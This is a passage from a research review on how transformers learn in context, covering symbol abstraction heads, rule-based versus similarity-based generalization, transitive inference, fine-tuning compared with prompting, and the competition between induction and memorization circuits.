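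Even a network with two layers and half a million weights showed signs of the mechanism. Three heads in its first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads in patching experiments, in their attention patterns and in what their outputs represented. GPT-2's failure was therefore probably due to its training, not its size. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn abstract templates of this kind.

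Li and Webb's main measure was the flip rate. They took the residual stream at the last token of the demonstration and averaged it over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Averaging over so many tokens leaves mostly what each pattern has in common, which gives a vector $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$ for the role A and $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$ for the role B at each layer $\ell$. In a new ABA prompt, they then swapped one for the other in every layer:

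$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the residual stream at that token. In ABB prompts the swap is reversed. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gives the other rule's answer. In the example above, a flip would change "tok22" to "tok7". A network that encoded roles differently for each token would have a low flip rate, because the averages would be little use for any particular prompt.

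Li and Webb used the flip rate to test how the mechanism depends on the diversity of the training data.

| What varied | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more tokens | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

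The result for 200 examples is the least surprising, since those networks memorized their training data and failed on new prompts. The second row is more informative because all its networks solved new prompts of the kind they were trained on. When every token is tied to one role, a network can solve such prompts without comparing anything. It can learn that "tok49" is always a B, detect it at the end of the demonstration, and choose whichever token of the test item is also a B.

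Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles at test time, so that tokens that had always been A's became B's. Networks trained on fully tied tokens failed with a vocabulary of 100 but succeeded with a much larger one, even though the shortcut would have worked throughout training. Perhaps a single comparison is easier to learn than the separate roles of thousands of tokens.

The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because the patterns differ in length as well as number. The two rules are patterns of three tokens, while the ten are patterns of five, such as ABCBA and AABAB. The added length alone might make shortcuts harder to find.

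The flip rates for vocabulary size and number of rules are also from one point in training, when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens and two rules, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long afterward. With 50 tokens, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise as accuracy did. Low diversity therefore delayed the mechanism in these networks but didn't prevent it. When they first solved the task with 50 tokens, the two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% and the 12-layer network had one of 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

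### Applying the rule without the later heads

Li and Webb's networks worked out the rule with symbol abstraction heads. They seem to have applied it by rotating part of the residual stream, and didn't use symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads for this step. At the final position, early layers store the test item's A token and B token in separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the vector. The output step reads only one subspace. Suppose it reads the B subspace. Under ABB, the right token is already there. Under ABA, the middle layers rotate the vector so that the A token moves into the B subspace.

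The evidence for this comes partly from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts to detect whether a token was the right answer. Because the right answer to an ABA prompt is always the A token, the probe could learn to detect either the role or the answer. They then tested it on ABB prompts, where the right answer is the B token, and also did the reverse, training on ABB and testing on ABA. Probes from the first five layers always detected the role, and probes from the last five always detected the answer. This fits a rotation in the middle layers, but the experiment only observed activations and didn't intervene on the rotation.

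The three-stage circuit in Llama is therefore only one way to use an abstract role. Li and Webb think a network may need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, before it develops the later heads. The number of demonstrations could also matter, since their prompts had only one, and a symbolic induction head would have nothing to combine.

### The same signatures without attention

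Li and Webb also tested whether the mechanism depends on features of the transformer, such as dot products and separate value vectors. They changed these features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

The flip rate stayed at 100% when a single matrix produced the query, key and value vectors, and when the MLPs had separate weights at each position. It averaged about 90% when a small neural network replaced the dot product. Li and Webb then removed attention by joining the vectors of all the tokens into one long vector and passing it through a plain MLP. The flip rate was 100% in all five runs. As in the transformer, it fell as more tokens became tied to roles. The MLP reached its highest accuracy after about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

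So these signatures can arise without comparison by attention. The network must still compare tokens in some way, because when any token can fill either role, it can only distinguish ABA from ABB by detecting which tokens are the same. The result is evidence against the idea that transformers form roles because of their architecture, but not against the idea that roles come from similarity.

The flip rate is also weaker evidence in the MLP. In a transformer, the swap affects the residual stream at a single token, so a flip is evidence that the network represents a role at that token. An MLP has no separate streams, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its entire hidden vector in every layer. A flip then shows that the network represents the rule in the same way for many different tokens, but not that it has assigned a role to any of them. They acknowledge that it is an open question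 how an MLP implements the mechanism.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that on template tasks, plain MLPs trained with standard methods fail on tokens missing from training, however much data they get. Transformers can succeed if the data are diverse enough and the answer is a number, such as 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". When the answer is itself an unseen token, large standard transformers can fail too. Li and Webb's results are compatible with the proof because their test prompts combined tokens in new ways but used only tokens from the training vocabulary, so MLPs may be able to recognize sameness only for tokens they were trained on.

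Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a task that tests binding more directly. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall", and their networks learned the task with arbitrary tokens for the names and attributes. Swapping an average vector for "first pair" with one for "second pair" made the network give the other attribute. This worked in 100% of prompts when any token could be a name or an attribute, and in 44% when each token was always one or the other. Both the transformer and an MLP reached 100%. The experiment supports the kind of binding that Yang and colleagues had to assume, though in small networks and not in Llama.

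### Beyond same and different

Many schemas involve relations other than sameness. Yang and colleagues tested some of these in Llama-3.1 70B with two further tasks. In letter-string problems, the model had to change one letter to its successor, as when "i j k" becomes "i j l", or to its predecessor. In verbal analogies, it had to complete a pair of synonyms or antonyms, such as "energetic :" after "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave". With two demonstrations, it solved 99% of the successor problems and 82% of the predecessor problems. It preferred the right word to a word with the opposite relation in 88% of the antonym problems and 77% of the synonym problems.

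Patching revealed the three stages in both tasks, again in early, middle and late layers, but the individual heads often differed. The table shows how well a head's score for one relation predicted its score for the other relation in the same task.

| Head | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Antonym and synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
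| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The symbolic induction heads that mattered for antonyms usually differed from those that mattered for synonyms. The symbol abstraction heads for verbal analogies were also nearly uncorrelated with those for ABA and ABB (0.08). Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shared strategy with some specialization. A more cautious reading is that the tasks share a sequence of steps, part of which the architecture imposes anyway, and that there is no general-purpose set of heads for finding relations.

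Unlike ABA, these tasks also require more than retrieving a token. The answer to "energetic :" is a word like "idle", which isn't in the last line. In the letter-string problems, MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model apparently retrieves the letter and then applies "successor" to it, using knowledge of the alphabet from in-weights learning. The roles determine which item to retrieve and which operation to apply, but the model learned the operation in training, as it did for capitals.

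The January kiwi prompt needs a different addition, because no token in "June grape" repeats another and a search for identical tokens within the line finds no match. A symbol abstraction head could in principle compare tokens by kind, such as month or fruit. But the experiments with ABA and ABB tested only exact identity, the extreme case of similarity, so they don't show whether a role still forms when the tokens merely resemble each other.

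Schemas like Gick and Holyoak's convergence principle are even further from simple similarity, because they involve several different relations, and relations between relations, such as one event causing another. Webb and colleagues argue that a relational bottleneck can handle these, because separate query and key matrices can represent one-way relations such as "greater than", and a second round of comparisons can take the first round's results as input. Altabaa and colleagues proved that one Abstractor layer can approximate any continuous relation between pairs of objects. These arguments concern what such networks could compute, and nobody has traced a comparable circuit for a causal schema in a language model.

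Neither set of experiments shows a model forming a schema it didn't already have. Random tokens ensure that the bindings are new, but text is full of repetition, so Llama's training data surely included patterns like ABA. Li and Webb tested their networks only on rules from the training data. A stricter test would leave one of their ten rules, say ABCBA, out of training and then check whether a network could apply it after a demonstration.

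## Whether models generalize from the prompt by similarity or by rule

Similarity and rules usually lead to the same answer, so a test needs a case where they differ. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used prompts like this one:

```
red triangle: hib
red square: hib
blue square: fep
blue triangle:
```

Color alone explains the three labels, so a rule-based learner will label the blue triangle "fep". Rule-based here means predicting from the few features that are enough to explain the known cases. An exemplar-based learner compares the blue triangle with the examples on all their features and faces a tie, because the triangle shares its shape with one "hib" and its color with the only "fep".

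In the general form of the partial-exposure test, the learner sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then has to label BX. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, tried it on simple learners whose behavior they could largely predict. A linear classifier ignored the irrelevant feature, a Gaussian process relied on it heavily, and a small neural network fell in between.

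### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Chan and colleagues began with small 12-layer transformers and artificial items. Each item was a vector with two halves, one for each feature, so neither feature had an advantage at the start.

In the experiment on learning from the prompt, the networks were trained on sequences of 12 labeled items and a test item, with labels assigned at random in every sequence. The test item always belonged to a class in the sequence, so rules and similarity worked equally well in training. On partial-exposure sequences, these networks chose the two candidate labels equally often. A network that was guessing would also have chosen the third, unrelated label in those sequences.

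To study in-weights learning, they kept every item's label fixed during training, left BX out, and filled the rest of each sequence with irrelevant items. These networks always labeled BX by the rule. The same architecture therefore generalized in opposite ways, depending on whether the information was in the prompt or in the weights.

Chan and colleagues then gave partial-exposure prompts to language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. Words are less neutral than artificial vectors, so the researchers added a control prompt with only the red triangle and the blue square, where color and shape are equally informative. The largest model tended to go by color in this control. They measured rule use by how much more often a model followed the informative feature in the test prompt than in the control. The 70-billion-weight model followed it more often in the test prompt both when it was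 color and when it was shape, which makes the model partly rule-based. The effect was smaller with 7 billion weights, and the smallest model behaved almost exactly as exemplar-based generalization predicts.

Adding layers, attention heads or classes did not make the small networks more rule-based, but changing the training data did. When Chan and colleagues trained them on partial-exposure sequences whose test item required the rule, the networks also applied it to new sequences. The researchers suggest that training on ordinary language encourages rule use in a similar way, and that this happens only in larger models. The experiment shows that training can remove the exemplar bias, but the link to language remains a conjecture.

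### Similarity with unequal weights

The test can fail to distinguish a rule from similarity if the learner weights features unequally, as Nosofsky's exemplar model allows. When similarity falls steeply with distance ($c = 5$ in his formula), the model gives "fep" a probability of 48% with equal weights on color and shape, but 94% with weights of 0.8 on color and 0.2 on shape. A learner that has worked out that color matters can therefore give the rule's answer while still comparing the blue triangle with each example.

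Chan and colleagues define an exemplar-based learner as one that uses many or all of the available features, which excludes a learner that compares examples on only the informative feature. Their test therefore measures whether a model concentrates on that feature, but not whether it still consults the examples afterward. The attention heads that Gao and Gao traced do both, since they match sentences by class alone, as a rule would, but still retrieve the label from a demonstration.

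The same formula makes one of the results more convincing. With equal weights, the probability of "fep" is slightly below 50% because the red square has a small but nonzero similarity to the blue triangle, which adds to the total for "hib". In the control prompt, without the red square, the probability is exactly 50%. Adding the red square should therefore move a model that sums similarities over all features slightly away from the rule, but the largest language model moved toward it.

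### Newer tests

These results date from October 2022, and the language models tested are older still. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave later models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o families a test much like the control. A prompt might call a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then ask about a yellow cube. The models preferred shape on average, whereas the model in the 2022 study preferred color, and the preference for shape was usually stronger when the objects appeared in pictures. In text, the models gave more weight to the feature that came first, so "An object that has color red and shape cube" led to different generalizations than the same description with shape first.

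Allen and colleagues suspect that the models treat word order as a hint about what matters, as a human listener might. They did not measure rule use, because their prompts did not determine which feature was correct. But their results show that the baseline for rule use can shift with the model, the format and the wording, so a control from one model can't be used for another.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies tests of this kind to six models that make predictions about tables from example rows in their input. Models with similar accuracy generalized in quite different ways. A common pattern was exemplar-based behavior in early layers and more rule-based behavior in later ones. If language models do something similar, whether they generalize by similarity or by rule could depend on the layer. However, the paper studies models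 built for tables, which are very different from text.

Two papers from autumn 2026 support different answers for language models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people readily extended a new verb from active to passive sentences based on its form, even when they had no meaning for it. Language models generalized differently, and the paper concludes that they differ from people in kind as well as degree. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages to argue that co-occurrence between symbols can't explain how well models follow rules. It grants that the models must have seen comparable patterns at some level of abstraction, so its argument counts against token matching but doesn't rule out more abstract kinds of similarity.

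### Transitive inference

If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small transformers draw this conclusion without training on it. The researchers ranked seven images of written characters from A to G. A two-layer network was trained to judge which of two neighbors in the ranking, such as B and C, was higher, then tested on pairs further apart, such as B and D.

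Networks that learned one fixed ranking in their weights judged pairs above chance at every distance in the ranking, and did better on distant pairs than on close ones. People and animals show this symbolic distance effect too. Other networks were given a new ranking in every sequence, with all the neighboring pairs listed in the context. They learned to judge neighbors almost perfectly but could not judge the non-neighboring pair B and D. Geerts and colleagues found induction heads in these networks, which looked up the matching pair and copied its answer. Adding MLPs made no difference.

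Among pairs that were not neighbors, these networks were above chance only on those that included A or G. Geerts and colleagues explain this by noting that a network can memorize that A always wins and G always loses. A vote among partly matching pairs would give the same pattern. For B against D, the votes cancel, because in the context B beats C but loses to A, and D beats E but loses to C. For A against C, the votes don't cancel, because A never loses. Replacing exact matching with graded matching would therefore not have produced transitive inference here.

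When training included distant pairs, the networks learned to judge them from the context, though without the distance effect. Training only on neighboring pairs leaves the relation between B and D undetermined, so the experiment reveals a bias rather than an inability.

One kind of pretraining reversed that bias. Geerts and colleagues trained networks on linear regression, with pairs of inputs and outputs in the context, and then tested them on rankings with no further training. These networks made transitive inferences, showed the distance effect, and had no induction circuit. A linear model of the comparison explains why. It gives each item a rank $r$ and predicts from the difference between ranks. If it has learned that neighbors differ by 1, then

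$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) = 1 + 1 = 2$$

The sign is right, and the difference is larger for distant pairs, which makes them easier.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that small transformers trained on neighboring pairs arranged the items along a single line in order of rank, and compared this to the mental number line of people and animals. The network can then compare two items by their positions, without chaining one premise to the next, so it's debatable whether this counts as following a rule. It generalizes beyond its examples because it learned a good space for comparing items, which may fit Shepard's account of generalization.

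Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large language models on questions about rankings, only some of which agreed with world knowledge (whales above dolphins above goldfish). Telling the model to imagine the items on a number line helped more than telling it to imagine them on a circle, except in the smallest model. The difference was largest when the ranking conflicted with world knowledge and the model had to rely on the prompt. This fits the experiments with small networks, but a circle is poorly suited to ordering things from smallest to largest, so that instruction may simply have been misleading. The questions that agreed with world knowledge also don't establish that in-weights learning produces transitive inference, because a model can use the stored fact that whales are bigger than goldfish without inferring anything.

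### The same examples in the prompt or in fine-tuning

Researchers can give a model the same examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data. The experiments with small networks might lead one to expect fine-tuning to generalize better than prompting.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found mostly the opposite with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used invented facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked for the reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp. In a test with invented celebrities, the model saw each name before its description and then had to give the name from the description. It was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning, when it always favored names that had been answers in training.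 The model also did better on syllogisms with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Putting the facts in the prompt gave hardly any advantage when the model knew only which larger category a category belonged to and had to infer the rest.

These results probably don't conflict with the earlier ones. The small networks that learned from context had practiced on tasks where matching was enough. Gemini had already learned from a vast amount of text how to use statements in its prompt, including how to reverse them. Fine-tuning added facts without practice in reversing those particular facts. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the data in a prompt and added these to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning improved and often did better than putting the data in the prompt. What the model has practiced seems to matter more than whether the new information is in the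 prompt or in the weights.

The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning is smaller with artificial languages. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuning did better on strings like those in training, and that the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning depended more than fine-tuning on which tokens the language used, even when the grammar was the same. This is hard to explain with a pure rule or schema account, since a grammar with open slots should work equally well with any set of tokens.

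Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the errors the two methods make when their accuracy is similar. Llama3-8B had to label pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line each pair lay. With up to 200 examples per class, the two methods learned about equally fast. But with few examples in the prompt, the model tended to give a pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. It also favored boundaries that separated pairs by which number was larger. The first tendency is matching on one feature at a time, and the second is a rule from pretraining. Both also appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models.

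The order of the examples could override all this. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every test item the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt already contained that item with the other label. This is a kind of rule-following, but the rule is unrelated to the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that a model can select among several procedures depending on the prompt.

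Fine-tuning made the model's activations for different inputs collapse into two groups, one for each label, from the middle layers on. With examples in the prompt, the activations continued to reflect the individual inputs. This matches the split that Chan and colleagues reported, because a rule can discard irrelevant features while a comparison with examples needs them. But a model can keep information without using it, so the activations are not enough to determine which procedure produced the answers.

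### Inferring the rule and applying it

If models relied on similarity because it was an easy shortcut, preventing the shortcut should help them generalize. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this with an architecture that separates working out the task from carrying it out. In a normal transformer, the test item can attend to every demonstration, but in theirs, one network first had to compress the demonstrations into a short vector, and a second network received only this vector and the test item. For a task like $y = z \cdot x$, where $z$ differs from prompt to prompt, the vector would ideally contain $z$.

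They trained the normal and modified transformers from scratch on tasks including regression, classification, pattern-completion puzzles from intelligence tests, and data on the effects of switching off genes. Both did well on new cases like those in training, with the normal transformer slightly ahead. The harder regression test used inputs spread three times as widely, where averaging over examples can't follow the trend. Both failed badly, the modified transformer slightly more so. For the puzzles and the gene data, the harder test used new combinations of familiar hidden variables, and both did about equally well.

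The compression had worked. On most tasks, a linear readout could recover the hidden variables from the vector, and changing the vector changed the predictions in the right way. Extra training to make the vector contain the right variables brought almost no improvement. Replacing the second network with the true formula, so that the model multiplied $z$ by $x$ without having to learn how, did help on most tasks. The exception was a task whose hidden variables were the weights of a whole neural network, which were probably too hard to infer.

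So a network can extract the right rule and still fail to apply it outside the range it was trained on. Bad extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on similarity. However, each of these networks was trained from scratch on one family of tasks, and a language model has had far more training in applying what it infers. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports that pretrained models identify a hidden concept behind the demonstrations and then use it in a further reasoning step.

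### A rule that similarity gets wrong

Similarity gives a tie in the partial-exposure test, but it gives the wrong answer in a task that Gray (2026) built in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The network predicts a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is the XOR of its own current value and those of its left and right neighbors, so it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by never scoring the network's predictions at places where that pattern occurred.

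Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose correct next value is 0. The other seven patterns compare with it as follows.

| Known patterns | Cells that differ from 110 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 010, 100, 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 000, 011, 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |

Changing any one cell changes the answer, so all the nearest neighbors are wrong. Let $w(d)$ be the weight of an example that differs in $d$ cells. The votes for 0 minus the votes for 1 are

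$$3w(2) - 3w(1) - w(3)$$

If closer examples count at least as much as more distant ones, this can't be positive. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian process regression with a Gaussian kernel and for random forests, which average many decision trees.

The network can still learn the missing entry because it has to predict four steps in a row from its own earlier predictions. A wrong value at a hidden place causes errors in later predictions nearby, some of which count in training. Gray confirmed that this indirect evidence is enough, because two steps always determine the hidden value, though one does not.

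With 50 passes through the training data, the two-layer transformer reached at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern in 8 of 80 runs, and these eight runs involved only two of the patterns. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Four of these patterns succeeded in all ten runs, and the other two succeeded in three and four. Gray fitted a formula to the outputs of two networks with perfect accuracy, and it had the structure of XOR.

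A second task, which chained two operations on whole numbers, gave a similar result, though without the proof. When Gray left one pair of operations out of training, the networks solved an average of 41.8% of the problems with that pair, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method.

This is good evidence that transformers can go beyond similarity, but it concerns in-weights learning. The network needed many passes through thousands of examples, and the experiment didn't require it to learn a rule from a prompt. The proof also applies only to similarity between raw inputs. After the transformer had processed the input, a random forest could predict the hidden answer from the activations 94% to 100% of the time, so examples that are neighbors in the raw input need not be neighbors inside the network. Finally, Chan and colleagues define a rule as a prediction from a few features, and XOR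 doesn't fit that definition because it depends on all three cells.

### A test for large models

A prompt version of Gray's task would close the gap in the partial-exposure test. The prompt would describe objects with three two-valued features, label seven of the eight combinations by XOR with invented words, and ask for the eighth. Nosofsky's attention weights can't rescue similarity here. Let $r_i$ be the factor by which a mismatch on feature $i$ reduces similarity, between 0 and 1. The total vote for the correct label minus the vote for the other one is then

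$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3) - 1$$

This is negative for every choice of weights. Together with partial exposure, the task separates three ways of generalizing:

| Prompt | Similarity on all features equally | Similarity with learned weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure, one irrelevant feature | Near tie | Rule's answer | Rule's answer |
| Partial exposure, several irrelevant features that match the wrong example | Wrong answer | Rule's answer, less reliably with each added feature | Rule's answer |
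| XOR with one combination missing | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |

The experimenter would have to run controls for each model separately, vary the order of the features, and avoid regular patterns in the order of the labels. The model should also answer without writing out its reasoning, because written reasoning could let it state and check a rule explicitly, which is a different ability. The test should cover several sizes of current models, since the trend that Chan and colleagues found is based on three sizes.

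A wrong answer to the XOR prompt would be less informative than a right one, because the seven examples don't logically determine the eighth and a model might not favor XOR over other rules that fit them. It would help to include rules that are more natural and depend on relations between objects. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) used one such rule, "shape has the minority color", for which data on human learners exist. The same red square can satisfy this rule in one group of objects and break it in another, so its resemblance to earlier red squares is a poor guide to the right answer.

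If a model passed, it might still be comparing examples on some internal feature, such as whether the number of mismatches is odd. Researchers could check this in a model with public weights by forming a task vector from the seven demonstrations and a dummy test item, then patching it into a prompt that contains only the eighth combination. A correct answer there couldn't come from comparing the new item with the demonstrations, because the model would no longer have access to them. A wrong answer would be inconclusive, since a single vector may not be able to carry the rule. Even a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model worked out the rule from the demonstrations or recognized one it had learned in training, because XOR is common in text about logic and programming.

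## How training data and architecture decide which mechanism forms

Nobody knows everything that a large language model's training text contained, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognized it from training. With small networks, researchers can choose the training tasks and then test on different ones. These experiments also provide evidence on whether transformers have one basic mechanism for in-context learning or several that compete.

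The training data matter a great deal. According to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), transformers learn to use the context when items appear in bursts, when there are many rare classes, and when an item's meaning changes from one sequence to the next. Ordinary text has all these properties. A rare surname, for example, may occur many times in one news story and then not again for thousands of pages.

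In 2023, Gautam Reddy studied this with a simpler task that several later papers adapted. Each prompt contains labeled items and a test item of the same kind as one of them. The labels stay fixed throughout training, so a network can either memorize them or look them up in the prompt. The same year, Raventós and colleagues reported a similar result in linear regression, where networks memorized the training tasks when there were few of them but learned to solve new tasks when there were many.

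### Four ways to continue a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind both kinds of solution. They used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They drew $K$ chains at random, each with its own table of transition probabilities among 10 states. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head and an MLP in each layer, to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. They also tested it on new chains.

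Core Francisco Park and colleagues found in 2024 that such networks use four strategies. An example with two states, a and b, shows how the strategies differ. Suppose the network was trained on two chains, one in which the state changes 90% of the time and another in which it changes 50% of the time. The prompt is "a b a b a".

| Strategy | What it does | Probability of b next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often each state occurs in the prompt | 43% |
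| 2-Gen | Counts what followed each earlier a | 75% |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the known chain from how often each state occurs, then uses that chain's transitions | 70% |
| 2-Mem | Identifies the known chain from which state follows which, then uses that chain's transitions | 87% |

The two "Gen" strategies add one imaginary occurrence to each count, so that a short prompt doesn't lead to certainty. 2-Gen therefore gives b a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2). 1-Mem can't distinguish the chains, because both produce a and b equally often, so it averages their predictions. 2-Mem calculates that four changes in a row are about 10 times as likely under the first chain, so its prediction comes mostly from that chain.

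If the sequence comes from the first chain, where the right answer is 90%, 2-Mem is the most accurate. But it can never give b a probability below 50% after an a, since neither known chain does, so it will do badly on a new chain in which a usually repeats. 2-Gen has no such limit, but it needs a longer prompt to be accurate.

### Two circuits

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that used 2-Gen had an induction head. Because its attention covered every earlier occurrence of the current state, its output reflected how often each state had come next. This is kernel regression with a kernel that is 1 for identical states and 0 for all others.

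Networks that used 2-Mem had a different circuit. As in an induction head, the first layer collected the previous state, but the first MLP then converted each pair of neighboring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention head didn't look for matches. It attended to the whole sequence almost evenly and so averaged these vectors, and the second MLP used the average and the current state $s_n$ to predict the next state:

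$$v = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{MLP}_2(s_n, v)$$

The average $v$ is a task vector that mainly encodes the probability of each known chain. When the researchers replaced it with the vector from a sequence generated by another chain, the network predicted with that chain's transitions. This is the retrieval that Xie and colleagues proposed, and the vector resembles the function vectors found in language models.

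So the same architecture can learn to match or to retrieve. Both circuits average over the prompt, but the induction head averages the tokens that followed earlier matches, while the other circuit averages evidence about which chain generated the prompt. Neither has roles that new tokens could fill, so the experiment provides little evidence about schema induction.

Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified network that had a task vector but couldn't form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and made the vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, it predicted new chains about as well as 2-Gen. The presence of a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the task during training.

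### Why generalization can appear and then vanish

All the networks began with 1-Gen, and what they learned next depended on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | What the network does after 1-Gen |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes the chains and never forms an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head and handles new chains, but later memorizes and loses this ability |
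| More than about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and keeps using it |

The lower threshold arises because two circuits, an induction head and one that memorizes the chains, compete to form first. An induction head takes equally long to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training gains more influence over the output and therefore more of the training signal, so the other stops developing. At 94 chains, some runs formed an induction head early and the rest still had none after 50,000 training steps, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

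The threshold appears to depend on how quickly the network learns to memorize relative to how quickly it learns to generalize. Nguyen and Reddy had already explained the threshold in another small transformer this way in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, and Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation directly. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised it tenfold. A limit on memorization capacity alone would not explain why slowing the induction circuit had any effect.

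Capacity seems to set the upper threshold. On the training chains, memorizing eventually predicts better than counting transitions in the prompt, so further training can shift a network that generalizes early toward memorizing. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described this kind of temporary generalization in 2023. But with enough chains, the network can't store and retrieve them all. In the simplified network, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the task vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, whereas adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs made almost no difference.

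The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because a finite training run can't show that a network will never memorize. The time between the appearance of generalization and its loss grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, which becomes infinite at $K = 7000$. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorized, gave about 5,000. Both estimates are far above the lower threshold.

Gibson and colleagues also propose an explanation for why induction heads form so abruptly. Copying the previous state into each position is useful only if a later head uses it, and that head has nothing to match until the copying works, so strengthening either one alone should bring almost no benefit. In a heavily simplified transformer, they found two small statistical biases that get both started, and once both are strong enough, the loss falls steeply. One bias is that a random chain is slightly more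 likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which favors attention to the previous state. When the researchers removed this bias from the data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as their theory predicted.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask instead which strategy an ideal learner would choose if it preferred simple solutions. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a fixed number of training tasks. Depending on the setting, the network had to estimate the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, perform linear regression, or label a noisy copy of an item from earlier in the sequence.

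They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor $M$ considers only the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor $G$ considers every task that could have been drawn. Their model says that the network's output is a mixture, $pM + (1-p)G$, in which the share $p$ depends on the amount of training $N$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

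$\Delta L$ is how much better $M$ fits the training data than $G$ does. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of $M$ and $G$, estimated by compressing their code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. $M$ has to list all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with their number. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to the network's outputs.

Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As $N$ grows, the better fit of $M$ outweighs its complexity and the network starts to memorize. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed to reach this point. With very many tasks, this point may come so late that generalization looks permanent.

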